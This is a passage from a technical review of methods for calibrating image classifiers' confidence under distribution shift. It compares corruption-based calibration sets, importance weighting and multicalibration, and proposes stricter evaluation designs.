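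Zou and colleagues obtain intermediate values by blending two calibrators, one fitted on the ordinary calibration set and one on a much harder set. The weight on the ordinary calibrator is a ratio of mean confidences:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mu_{\text{test}}}{\mu_0}$$

For the foggy batch, α is 0.84/0.95, or about 0.88. On clean data, α is close to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on the ordinary calibrator.

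Because they had the labels, they could also try every weight between 0 and 1 and compare the best one with the weight computed from mean confidence. The two were quite close on a newly collected set of ImageNet-style photographs. The gap was larger on sketches and on photographs that other researchers had selected because a network got them wrong. Mean confidence therefore seems a better guide to moderate shifts than to extreme ones.

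Zou and colleagues say that earlier methods that modify the calibration set, including the one by Salvador and colleagues, typically cannot adapt to the test data. That description fits STS and the noisy pool but not SAC, which responds to the test data, although only in six steps.

### Fixed severities or accuracy targets

Salvador and colleagues use the benchmark's five severities of pixelation for every network, so they avoid the search that Tomani and colleagues have to run for each noise level. Clean images make up a sixth of the STS pool and about a tenth of the noisy pool.

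| | TS-P | STS | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Gaussian noise | pixelation | pixelation |
| Levels | ten, tuned to the network's accuracy | clean and five fixed severities | clean and five fixed severities |
| Temperatures | one | one | six |
| Needed in use | nothing | nothing | unlabelled images from a single shift |

The disadvantage is that severity levels chosen by people may not reflect how much a corruption affects a network. Salvador and colleagues found two corruptions that make poor calibration sets. Brightened images gave almost the same distribution of confidences as clean ones, even at the top severity, so all six sets led to nearly the same correction. Frosted-glass blur cut accuracy to about half of that on clean images even at its lowest severity, and the five damaged sets were much alike, so none of them matched a mild shift.

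They repeated their experiments with other corruptions in the calibration set. The choice of corruption made little difference on CIFAR-10 but mattered more on ImageNet, especially for the Single Image method. They conclude that sets should be chosen by the changes in confidence and accuracy, not by nominal severity. They also suspect that results would improve if a corruption's strength were proportional to the loss of accuracy. The search by Tomani and colleagues does almost exactly this for noise.

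The spacing of the severity levels affects the two methods differently. STS fits one temperature to all the sets together, so a corruption with three severities at which the classifier nearly fails would raise the temperature for every image, including clean ones. In SAC, such a set affects only the batches matched to it. SAC needs the means to cover the range of likely shifts without large gaps.

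The type of corruption and the method for using it can be chosen independently. An engineer could tune pixelation instead of noise to ten accuracy targets, or could keep the ten noisy copies separate, fit a temperature on each, and select one by mean confidence.

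## When does a correction fitted on one shift hold on another?

The noisy pool, STS and SAC all apply a correction learned from one kind of damage to another kind. The correction will transfer if, at each level of confidence, the network is right equally often on the simulated and new images. Nobody can check this for a shift that hasn't happened yet, so researchers have looked for assumptions that would guarantee it. The best-known guarantees need the old and new data to overlap, and image corruptions mostly break that assumption.

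### The transfer condition

Write *c*_q(*p*) for the network's calibration curve on a distribution *q*, that is, its accuracy at original confidence *p*. The ideal correction for *q* replaces each *p* with *c*_q(*p*). An engineer who has only a simulated set *s* can't learn that curve. With enough data, a flexible calibrator such as isotonic regression learns *c*_s instead, provided that curve never decreases. On *q*, it is then wrong by |*c*_s(*p*) − *c*_q(*p*)| at confidence *p*, so

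$$\text{calibration error on } q \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim q}\,\bigl|c_s(p) - c_q(p)\bigr|$$

The average weights each confidence by how often it occurs in *q*, so a large difference at a rare confidence adds little to it. Suppose the network is right on 45% of the simulated images at confidence 0.6 and 70% at 0.9, and on 50% and 72% of the images from the new shift. If a quarter of the new predictions have confidence 0.6 and the rest have 0.9, the bound is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.02, or about 0.03.

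The true error can be smaller than the bound because mistakes sometimes cancel. Suppose the calibrator maps both 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.6, and the new accuracies at those two levels are 55% and 65%. If the two levels have equal numbers of predictions, the merged group is right 60% of the time and its error is zero.

The bound depends on the two curves, not on how similar the images look. But the simulated set has to cover the confidences the new shift produces, since a set with no predictions below 0.5 provides no information about the curve there.

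In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) study the same property for binary classifiers. They call a classifier invariant if the share of positive cases at each output value is the same across domains, such as hospitals. They prove that a single function can then calibrate the classifier on all of those domains without raising its mean squared error on any of them. Conversely, a classifier calibrated on every domain must be invariant.

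### Equal confidence with different accuracy

Suppose a network has confidence 0.8 on every image from two shifts, but is right 80% of the time on the first and 50% on the second. A correction that depends only on confidence has to return the same number for both, although the first needs 0.8 and the second needs 0.5. Returning 0.65 leaves a calibration error of 15 percentage points on each, and any other value increases the error on one of them.

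This could happen to a network that recognises cows partly by the grass around them. It might be just as confident about photographs of horses in a field but wrong far more often.

The two shifts have the same distribution of confidences, and therefore the same mean, so SAC would choose the same temperature for both. An engineer would need labels or other information about the images to tell the shifts apart.

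A correction can also transfer when the two shifts have different mean confidences. Suppose the network makes every prediction at a confidence of 0.9 or 0.6, and under both the simulated shift and the new one it is right on 80% of those at 0.9 and 50% of those at 0.6. If four fifths of the predictions are at 0.9 in the simulated set but only one fifth are in the new data, the mean confidences are 0.84 and 0.66, and the accuracies are 74% and 56%. A correction that maps 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.5 is still exactly right for both. Choosing a calibration set by mean confidence could reject this one in favour of a set with a closer mean but a different relationship between confidence and accuracy.

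### What a single temperature can carry over

Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature, on the simulated set. The correction therefore transfers if that temperature also suits the new shift, which is a weaker requirement than the two shifts having the same calibration curve.

With two classes, let *d* be the gap between the logits and σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) the confidence that a gap of *u* produces. Setting the derivative of the negative log-likelihood to zero shows that the fitted temperature satisfies

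$$\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[d \cdot \sigma(d/T)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[d \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{correct})\bigr]$$

In words, average confidence equals accuracy when each prediction is weighted by its logit gap. Very different calibration curves can meet this condition at the same *T*.

A temperature fitted on a simulated set can be the best one for a new shift and still leave the network poorly calibrated there. For example, suppose gaps of 2 and 4 are equally common, and in the simulated set the network is right 73% of the time at a gap of 2 and 88% of the time at a gap of 4. A temperature of 2 fits perfectly. Now suppose that under the new shift the network is right 83% of the time at both gaps. Confidence is then 10 points too low at the small gap and 5 points too high at the large one. Errors at the large gap count double in the fit, so the two cancel and the best temperature is still 2, but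 the ECE on the new shift is 0.075.

Small errors in the temperature matter little, though. With two classes, making *T* 10% too large or too small changes the confidence by less than 2.5 percentage points. Large errors do matter, as with the imaginary network that needed a temperature of 2 on clean images and 5.9 on blurred ones.

With more than two classes, the confidence after temperature scaling depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes, as well as on the original confidence. If a network gives 0.8 to one class and 0.2 to a single rival, *T* = 2 lowers the confidence to 0.67. If the 0.2 is spread evenly over 999 rivals, the same temperature lowers it to 0.06. The example of the two shifts still holds with more than two classes if both shifts produce the same logits, not just the same confidence.

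### Reweighting the calibration set

An engineer who has unlabelled images from the new setting can try to make the calibration set resemble them. Importance weighting counts each labelled image more heavily if images like it are more common in the new data. Let *s*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) be the densities of image *x* in the calibration set and the new data, and let *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*s*(*x*). For any loss ℓ that is an average over examples,

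$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_s[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)]$$

Suppose 90% of the calibration images are clear and 10% are foggy, while a new camera produces equal numbers of each. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for clear images and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for foggy ones. If the network is right on 90% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones, its accuracy on the calibration set is 87% before weighting and 75% after, and 75% is the correct figure for the new camera.

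The identity assumes covariate shift, meaning that the relation between image and label stays the same. It also assumes that the calibration set contains every kind of image that occurs in the new data, because otherwise the weight has a zero in its denominator.

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) used this identity to build a method, later called CPCS, in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. The densities of images are unknown, so they estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell calibration images from new ones. If it gives an image a probability *r* of coming from the calibration set, the estimated weight is (1 − *r*)/*r*, so *r* = 0.2 gives a weight of 4. They then fit a temperature on the weighted calibration set.

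Their theorem bounds the calibration error on the new data, assuming covariate shift and that no weight exceeds *U*. The bound multiplies the second classifier's excess error by (1 + *U*)⁴. When *U* is 9, that factor is 10,000, so the guarantee is informative only when the two distributions are close. To bring them closer, CPCS also trains a new layer of features on which the second classifier can barely distinguish the two sets. Park and colleagues describe this step as a heuristic.

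Their results, given in the table as ECE in per cent, show what happens when the assumptions fail. USPS and MNIST are collections of handwritten digits, and SVHN has photographs of house numbers. The last row compares photographs of office objects taken with a good camera to product pictures from Amazon.

| Calibrated on → tested on | No correction | TS | Weighted TS | Full CPCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
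| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Camera → Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting alone worked very well between the two sets of handwritten digits. From handwriting to house numbers, its error was more than twice that of ordinary temperature scaling. Most of the estimated weights for that shift were close to zero, and Park and colleagues suggest that having few relevant examples made the fit unreliable. The full method did better, but its ECE on house numbers had a standard deviation of 5.6 points over ten runs.

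*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) introduces TransCal, which makes the same two assumptions and tries to shrink the large weights. TransCal raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which it fits along with the temperature. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 100 becomes 10, and with λ = 0, every image counts equally. It also subtracts correction terms to reduce the random variation in the estimated error.

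TransCal minimises a weighted ECE, while CPCS uses the Brier score. The weighting identity holds exactly for the Brier score because that score is an average over examples. It is only approximate for ECE, which takes an absolute value within each bin.

Wang and colleagues tested TransCal on Office-Home, which has artistic pictures, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs of the same 65 classes. Over nine changes of domain, the average ECE was 26.8% without correction, 16.8% with ordinary temperature scaling, 19.8% with CPCS and 13.5% with TransCal. CPCS therefore did worse on average than ordinary temperature scaling, which ignores the shift. A temperature fitted with labels from the new domain reduced the average ECE to 6.2%, less than half of what remained after TransCal.

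### Why corruptions break the overlap assumption

Images with strong Gaussian noise almost never occur in a collection of clean photographs, so reweighting the clean images cannot reproduce the distribution of noisy ones. A classifier can learn to separate the two almost perfectly, and nearly every clean image then gets a weight close to zero.

The covariate shift assumption doesn't help here even if it is true, because the relation between image and label among clean photographs places no limit on the labels of images that never occur among them. Adding simulated damage to the calibration set extends its coverage only to the kinds of damage simulated. A set of clean, noisy and pixelated images covers any mixture of those three, but not foggy images.

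If the weights depend on confidence instead of the image, the two sets overlap again, because clean and foggy photographs both produce some predictions at 0.7. This weighting relies on a different assumption, that accuracy at each confidence stays the same, which is the transfer condition again. Where it holds, isotonic regression needs no weights. Temperature scaling may still benefit from them, because it fits one temperature to all predictions, and the best fit depends on how common each confidence is.

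In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tried confidence-based weights as one way to estimate a network's accuracy on unlabeled data. The method measures the network's accuracy at each confidence level on clean images, then averages those accuracies over its confidences on the new images. After temperature scaling on clean data, the estimates were off by an average of 10.2 percentage points on corrupted CIFAR-10, 11.5 on corrupted CIFAR-100 and 10.1 on corrupted ImageNet.

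These figures are relevant to the transfer condition because the error of such an estimate is the difference between the two calibration curves, averaged over the new data, with positive and negative differences cancelling. The average gap without cancellation is at least as large, so the clean curve was wrong for corrupted images by at least about 10 points on average, apart from the effect of binning. This measures only how well clean data stands in for corrupted data, not how well one corruption stands in for another.

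### What unlabelled images cannot settle

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method using labelled old data and unlabelled new data can work for every kind of shift. Even with perfect knowledge of the distributions these data come from, a method can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the shift fixes the relation between new inputs and their labels.

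The limit also applies to calibration. If a classifier is calibrated on the new data, its mean confidence equals its accuracy there. A method that guaranteed calibration without labels would therefore reveal the accuracy, which the theorem rules out.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bell curves, but a medical test is a simpler example. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. A classifier that uses only this test gives a patient who tests positive a 75% chance of being ill, and a patient who tests negative an 87.5% chance of being healthy. At a new clinic, 360 of 1,000 patients test positive.

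Two kinds of shift could produce exactly the same unlabelled data. Under covariate shift, a given test result implies the same chance of illness as before, so 270 of the 360 patients who test positive are ill and the classifier is right 83% of the time. Under label shift, the clinic sees fewer ill patients, but the test responds to illness as before. The number of positive results then implies that 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and only 90 of them are among the 360. The classifier's 75% confidence that these 360 patients are ill should then be 25%, and its overall accuracy is 72%.

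Corruption benchmarks avoid this ambiguity because a corrupted test set contains the same objects in the same proportions as the clean one. In deployment, the objects and their proportions can both change.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and accuracy estimates can be good in practice. Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence, which chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of clean-data predictions above it equals the accuracy on that data. The share of predictions above the same threshold on new data is then the estimated accuracy there. With temperature-scaled confidence, the estimates were off by 4.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 2.5 on corrupted ImageNet, much less than with the confidence-based weights. But the method also makes an assumption about the shift, and some shifts violate it. When familiar classes contained kinds of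 object that were absent from training, the average error rose as high as 20 points on one collection of inanimate objects.

### Calibration on several domains

Labelled data from several domains can replace some of these assumptions. Wald and colleagues note that a classifier calibrated on each of several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them. For example, if predictions made with confidence 0.7 are right 70% of the time in every domain, they are also right 70% of the time in the mixture.

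Fitting one calibrator on pooled data gives a weaker guarantee. In the example of two shifts where every prediction has confidence 0.8, pooling them equally lowers the confidence to 0.65. That is right for an equal mixture, but if the first shift later supplies 90% of the images, accuracy is 77% and the corrected confidence is 12 points too low. The noisy pool and the STS pool both have this weakness, because their designers chose the proportions of light and heavy damage.

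To go beyond mixtures, Wald and colleagues need much stronger assumptions. They consider a linear classifier with Gaussian features. Some features, such as signs of disease in an X-ray, have a stable relation to the label. Others, such as marks that technicians put on the film, are spurious, meaning that their relation to the label varies by domain. If there are *m* spurious features and the classifier is calibrated on more than 2*m* sufficiently varied domains, it must give every spurious feature a weight of zero. It is then also calibrated on every unseen domain of the same form.

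With ten spurious features, this takes at least 21 domains, and the theorem assumes unlimited data in each. Wald and colleagues call their theory more a motivation than a full justification for using the idea with deep networks. Image networks are not linear, their features need not be Gaussian, and ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, several of them similar.

Post-hoc calibration also does not stop a network from relying on grass to recognise cows, whereas the theorem describes a classifier whose weights already ignore such spurious features. Apart from chance cancellations, one correction can work on several domains only if their calibration curves already agree.

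### Multicalibration and universal adaptability

Multicalibration began as a way to treat groups of people fairly. Under ordinary calibration, a risk score can be correct on average but too high for one group and too low for another. Multicalibration requires the errors to be small for every group in a chosen family, including overlapping groups and weighted groups, in which some people count more than others.

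Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, showed that this also protects against certain shifts. Let *f*(*X*) be the predicted probability of an outcome *Y*, and let *H* be a family of weighting functions. Their version of multicalibration requires, for every *h* in *H*,

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_s[h(X)\,(Y - f(X))]\bigr| \le \alpha$$

If *H* contains the importance weight *w* for some new population, then by the weighting identity the left side equals the average prediction error on that population, so the average prediction there is within α of the true rate. The analyst needn't know the new population in advance or estimate its weights. If *w* is only close to a member of *H*, the error bound grows by the distance between them.

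Kim and colleagues tested this on two health surveys of about 20,000 American adults each, predicting deaths within 15 years. The death rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, so using the first rate for the second population is off by 10.1 points. Conventional reweighting reduced the error to 2.4 points. An ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an error of 1.1 points. Adjusting it for multicalibration lowered this to 0.5 without any data from the second survey. The choice of *H* mattered in another experiment, on voting, where a predictor adjusted with weighting functions based on decision trees had considerable errors when the shift followed a smooth logistic formula.

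This guarantee covers the average outcome but not calibration at each confidence level. A stricter version requires the weighted error to be zero within each group of cases that share a prediction. According to Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Kim and others showed that this version keeps a predictor calibrated on the new data, again if *H* contains the right weight and the relation between input and outcome is unchanged. Later extensions keep the requirement on *H*. *HappyMap* (2023) applies the approach to measures of uncertainty, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a transfer result whose error depends on how close the true weight is to the chosen family.

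Wu and colleagues go beyond covariate shift by letting the weighting functions depend on the outcome as well as the input. They prove that multicalibration is then equivalent to a form of invariance, in which one predictor remains the best possible function of its features in every domain. The family of weighting functions must still contain the weights for all of those domains. Enlarging the family to be safe leaves fewer predictors that can satisfy multicalibration, and if it includes the outcome itself as a weight, only a predictor that is never wrong can do so.

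Image corruptions are a problem for multicalibration, as they are for importance weighting, because no weighting of clean images can reproduce foggy ones. Multicalibration on clean data therefore gives no guarantee in fog. Multicalibration on a set of simulated corruptions would protect against new mixtures of those corruptions, but a calibrator that uses only the network's confidence can't always be multicalibrated on them. To return 0.8 under one shift and 0.5 under another for the same confidence, it needs another input, such as the image itself, and labelled examples of both shifts.

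## Do the gains carry over to corruptions left out of the calibration set?

Calibrating on one kind of corruption usually helps with other kinds too. Both 2021 papers tested this by fitting calibrators on one kind and measuring their error on others. The average results were good, especially on CIFAR-10, but there were some failures. In a later rerun, the noise method made temperature scaling worse at four of five severities.

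### Calibrating on noise

Tomani and colleagues used four networks trained on CIFAR-10 and seven trained on ImageNet. For each network, they fitted five calibrators twice, once on clean images and once on the noise pool. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks on the nine geometric changes described earlier, and the ImageNet networks on the ImageNet-C corruptions. For each type of change, they combined the predictions at ten strengths and calculated one ECE, and they averaged the ECEs over the types.

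The table gives the mean of their results over the networks for each data set.

| Calibrator | CIFAR-10, fitted on clean | CIFAR-10, fitted on noise | ImageNet, fitted on clean | ImageNet, fitted on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS | 0.159 | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.062 |
| ETS | 0.152 | 0.099 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| TS-IR | 0.174 | 0.085 | 0.133 | 0.041 |
| IR | 0.175 | 0.077 | 0.139 | 0.049 |
| IRM | 0.161 | 0.087 | 0.071 | 0.059 |
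| no correction | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.113 | 0.113 |

Noise lowered the average error of every calibrator on both data sets. Of the CIFAR-10 networks, VGG19, whose results appeared earlier, gained the most.

Tomani and colleagues write that their approach outperformed the standard calibrators for all architectures, but their figures show that 4 of the 55 combinations of network and calibrator got worse. The largest increase in error was on the ImageNet version of VGG19, where noise raised the error of temperature scaling from 0.045 to 0.093. ETS also got worse on that network, from 0.047 to 0.075. The other two were IRM on Xception (0.076 to 0.101) and temperature scaling on ResNet-50 (0.049 to 0.050).

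On ImageNet, isotonic regression improved so much partly because it did badly when fitted on clean images, with a higher error than no correction at all for six of the seven networks. An engineer choosing by these averages would have used ETS, which had an error of 0.063. Switching from ETS to TS-IR-P, the best of the noise-fitted calibrators, lowers the error by 0.022, compared with a drop of 0.090 for isotonic regression.

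Some noise-fitted calibrators also did worse than no correction. For MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, the uncorrected error was 0.063, and only IR-P improved on it, at 0.046. Errors for the other four ranged from 0.066 to 0.099, though all four beat their clean-fitted versions. On VGG19, three of the five did worse than no correction. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), a study of recent image models, also reports that standard post-hoc calibration helped under mild corruption but sometimes did more harm than good under severe corruption. A fair test therefore has to compare noise-fitted calibrators with the uncorrected network as well as with clean-fitted calibrators.

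Proper scores improve less on ImageNet. Fitting temperature scaling on noise lowered the negative log-likelihood of all four CIFAR-10 networks by 0.12 to 0.21, but on ImageNet the change ranged from a rise of 0.05 to a fall of 0.06. IR-P did well on ECE and the Brier score, but its negative log-likelihood was higher than with no correction for ten of the eleven networks. This is probably because isotonic regression, which fits a separate function for each class, can give the true class a probability close to zero. That sharply raises the negative log-likelihood but has little effect on ECE.

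### Mild and severe damage

Pooling all corruption strengths before calculating ECE can hide errors. Suppose a calibrator gives 1,000 lightly rotated images and 1,000 heavily rotated ones a confidence of 0.7, and the network is right on 85% of the first group and 55% of the second. Pooled accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is zero, even though the confidence is off by 15 percentage points in each group.

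This favours the noise method, because its calibration set also ranges from clean images to severe damage. A calibrator that is underconfident on mild damage and overconfident on severe damage can still have a low pooled error.

Zou and colleagues reran the noise method as a baseline for their own method and reported each severity separately. They used a ResNet-152 on ImageNet-C, with temperature scaling and with a spline calibrator, which fits a smooth curve instead of a step function. The table shows mean ECE in per cent.

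| Calibrator | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 12.4 | 15.5 |
| TS, fitted on clean | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| TS, fitted on noise | 9.3 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| spline, fitted on clean | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| spline, fitted on noise | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Noise helped temperature scaling only at severity 5, and it helped the spline at severities 4 and 5. At severities 1 and 2, both noise-fitted calibrators did worse than no correction. Zou and colleagues suggest that the noisy calibration set resembles severely shifted data more than mildly shifted data. That fits the set's design, since the network gets more than half of the pool wrong.

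Averaged over the five severities, the error of temperature scaling was 4.4% when fitted on clean images and 7.2% when fitted on noise. Tomani and colleagues had found a small improvement for their ResNet-152, from 4.3% to 3.7%. The clean-fitted figures nearly agree, but the noise-fitted ones do not. One possible reason is pooling, which lets overconfidence on some images cancel underconfidence on others. Little cancels with a temperature fitted on clean images, because it mostly leaves the network overconfident on corrupted ones. A temperature fitted on noise can be too low for some images and too high for others, so more can cancel. The two networks also had different weights, and Zou and colleagues may have built the noisy set differently.

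Tomani and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their own plots of error by severity. For TS-P, ETS-P and TS-IR-P, error under small shifts was about as high as with no correction, and it fell as the shift grew. They report that IR-P kept error low at every severity. Zou and colleagues did not rerun IR-P, so their results do not contradict that claim.

### Calibrating on reduced contrast

Salvador and colleagues used the networks and uncertainty methods from Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark, which uses a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They set aside 5,000 test images for calibration and tested on corrupted versions of the rest. In the earlier version of their work, they calibrated on images with reduced contrast and tested on the other corruption types, of which there were 15 for ImageNet. They measured ECE separately for each corruption type and severity, then averaged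 the results, so errors at different severities could not cancel out.

The next table shows mean ECE for the plain network. The Single Image method needs only the image itself, while the Multi-Image method uses the mean confidence of the test images to choose a calibration set.

| Data | Method | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no correction | 0.102 | 0.175 | 0.279 |
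| CIFAR-10 | TS, fitted on clean | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.161 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single Image | 0.042 | 0.081 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Image | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.119 |
| ImageNet | no correction | 0.053 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| ImageNet | TS, fitted on clean | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.165 |
| ImageNet | Single Image | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| ImageNet | Multi-Image | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.109 |

Both methods did much better than no correction, but on CIFAR-10 ordinary temperature scaling alone achieved most of that gain. At severity 5, the Single Image method lowered the error from 0.279 to 0.154, while temperature scaling fitted on clean images lowered it to 0.161. The Single Image method's Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.214 against 0.213. The corrupted images helped more on ImageNet, where the Single Image method's error at severity 5 was 0.030 lower than temperature scaling's.

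The Multi-Image method did better still, but under ideal conditions, because each test set contained one corruption at one severity.

Salvador and colleagues' methods consistently lowered the plain network's average ECE, but they sometimes raised ECE when added to an ensemble of ImageNet networks, contrary to the paper's claim of consistent reductions. The Multi-Image correction raised the ensemble's ECE from 0.027 to 0.045 at severity 3, and also raised it at severities 2 and 4. An ensemble loses less calibration under mild corruption, so a correction learned on corrupted images can overshoot. Salvador and colleagues suggest that the choice of corruption should take this robustness into account.

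The table groups their ImageNet results by the benchmark's corruption families to show where the correction transfers best. It gives ECE for the plain network at severity 5, and the last column lists the corruption type with the highest error after the Multi-Image correction.

| Family | No correction | Single Image | Multi-Image | Worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (4 types) | 0.304 | 0.233 | 0.187 | shot noise, 0.212 |
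| Blur (4 types) | 0.149 | 0.090 | 0.073 | zoom blur, 0.081 |
| Weather (4 types) | 0.167 | 0.109 | 0.089 | spatter, 0.140 |
| Digital (3 types) | 0.171 | 0.103 | 0.082 | elastic distortion, 0.155 |

The correction learned on low-contrast images helped with every family of corruptions, including noise, which looks nothing like reduced contrast. But confidence on the most severe shot noise was still wrong by 21 percentage points, about twice the overall average of 11. The Multi-Image method removed about 38% of the error for noise and roughly half for the other families.

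The Multi-Image method made the plain ImageNet network's calibration worse in four of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Three of these were moderate blur, such as defocus blur at severity 2, where ECE rose from 0.049 to 0.058. The fourth was elastic distortion at severity 1, where ECE rose from 0.026 to 0.042.

These figures come from the binned corrections in the earlier version, so results for STS and SAC may differ.

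### Does the choice of corruption matter?

Salvador and colleagues checked whether contrast was a lucky choice by calibrating on other corruptions in turn, each time leaving the chosen one out of the test. The choice of corruption mattered more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Most choices still improved calibration on ImageNet, but there were exceptions when they added the Multi-Image method to ensembles or dropout networks.

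The study has two weaknesses. First, it leaves the corruption used for calibration out of the test, so each calibration set is tested on different corruptions and can score better just because its own corruption is hard. If shot noise has the highest error, calibrating on shot noise removes the hardest case from the average. Second, the study removes only one corruption at a time. Calibrating on shot noise still leaves Gaussian, impulse and speckle noise in the test, and success on these similar corruptions is weak evidence of success on fog.

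It is also unclear which version of the method the published figure shows. The revised paper calibrates on pixelation, but the figure's caption in the appendix still mentions contrast and the Single Image method, so the figure may be unchanged from the earlier version.

In the comparison described earlier, Tomani and colleagues fitted calibrators on either noise or four familiar corruptions. On geometrically changed CIFAR-10 images, fitting a temperature on the four corruptions improved calibration about half as much as fitting it on noise. Across the five calibrators, the improvement from the four corruptions ranged from 39% of the improvement from noise for isotonic regression to 59% for ETS.

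The noise may have done better because it was stronger. ImageNet accuracy figures from Tomani and colleagues also suggest that the four corruptions are weaker. At the highest strength, the network still correctly classified 48% of images with altered saturation, 31% with spatter, 18% with speckle noise and 10% with Gaussian blur, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Tomani and colleagues give no such figures for CIFAR-10, the dataset used in the comparison.

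The results by Zou and colleagues make this explanation more plausible, since the noise method did best on severe damage and the geometric test includes many severely damaged images. Reporting the comparison by severity would help settle this. If noise did better only because it was stronger, the four corruptions should do better than noise on lightly rotated images.

### How unseen were the test corruptions?

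A corruption left out of the calibration set can still closely resemble one in it. The ImageNet test for calibrators fitted on Gaussian noise included shot, speckle and impulse noise. Shot noise varies randomly from pixel to pixel, as Gaussian noise does, but its size depends on brightness. Speckle noise also scales with brightness, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

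It is also unclear whether Gaussian noise itself was in the test. Tomani and colleagues say they used 19 previously unseen corruption types, but their table of accuracies lists only 18, leaving out Gaussian noise.

If this overlap explained the whole improvement, ECE on each of the three similar noise types would have to fall by six times the average fall across all 18 types. For isotonic regression on ResNet-50, the average ECE fell by 0.105, so each noise type would need a fall of 0.63, which is hardly possible. The calibrator must therefore have improved on other corruptions as well. For temperature scaling on DenseNet-169, however, the average fell by only 0.020, so a fall of 0.12 on each noise type could account for the whole gain.

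The CIFAR-10 test avoids this problem because rotating or moving a picture adds no pixel noise. This makes it better evidence of transfer than the ImageNet test, and it also shows larger gains. But the nine geometric changes amount to fewer than nine independent successes, because rotating left is nearly the same test as rotating right, and the different ways of moving the picture are also much alike.

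The contrast method also has an overlap, between contrast and fog. The benchmark lists contrast as digital and fog as weather, but Yin and colleagues found that both mostly affect broad, gradual variations in the image. Removing every digital corruption from the test would therefore leave fog in it. The benchmark's four families are a reasonable start, but a careful test would also check which corruptions affect the image, or the network's outputs, in similar ways.

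### A stricter test

A stricter experiment would leave whole families of corruptions out of the calibration set. The researcher would fit the calibrator on noise alone and test it on blur, weather, digital and geometric changes, then repeat this by calibrating on each of the other families in turn. The researcher would have to choose the severity, calibrator and number of bins without using the test families. To compare noise fairly with pixelation or blur, the researcher would also adjust the strength of each until they all produced the same range of accuracies.

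Evaluations should report results separately for each corruption and severity, along with the worst case. They should also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which shows whether confidence is too high or too low. A calibrator whose confidence is 10 points too low on mild fog and 10 points too high on severe fog needs a different fix from one whose confidence is 10 points too high on both.

Each result also needs a comparison with the best temperature for that shift. A researcher can find this temperature by fitting it on half of the labelled shifted images and testing it on the other half. An engineer could not do this before the shift occurs, but the comparison shows how much of the error a better temperature could have removed.

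Let *L*(*T*) be the average negative log-likelihood on the shifted test images at temperature *T*. The share of the possible improvement that simulated damage achieves is

$$\text{share} = \frac{L(T_{\text{clean}}) - L(T_{\text{simulated}})}{L(T_{\text{clean}}) - L(T_{\text{best}})}$$

For the imaginary network from earlier, the clean temperature was 2, fitting on a half-and-half pool gave 2.85, and the best temperature for blurred images was 5.9. Their losses on blurred images are 0.743, 0.695 and 0.673, respectively. The pooled temperature achieves 0.048 of the possible 0.070 reduction in loss, a share of about 69%. The share would be 100% if the pooled temperature did as well as the best one, and negative if it did worse than the clean one.

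When the clean temperature is already close to the best one, the denominator is near zero and the share becomes unstable, so the losses should be reported too. For isotonic regression, the comparison is with the same calibrator fitted on labelled images from the new shift.

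## Do the gains carry over to natural changes in the data?

Researchers have tested simulated calibration sets on only a few natural shifts, with mixed results. Adding noise to the calibration images helped a ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, and pixelating them helped with most changes of domain. But on newly collected photographs and on sketches, a temperature fixed in advance was hardly better than one fitted on clean images.

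### Familiar objects in unfamiliar settings

Tomani and colleagues tested only one natural shift, using ObjectNet's photographs of household objects. They measured the ECE of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. All five calibrators gave a lower ECE when fitted on the noise pool than when fitted on clean images. They plot these results but don't list the numbers.

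Noise had not helped temperature scaling for this network on the ImageNet corruptions. The better result on ObjectNet may be due to the severity of the shift. ImageNet networks make many mistakes on ObjectNet, and the noise method does best on badly damaged images.

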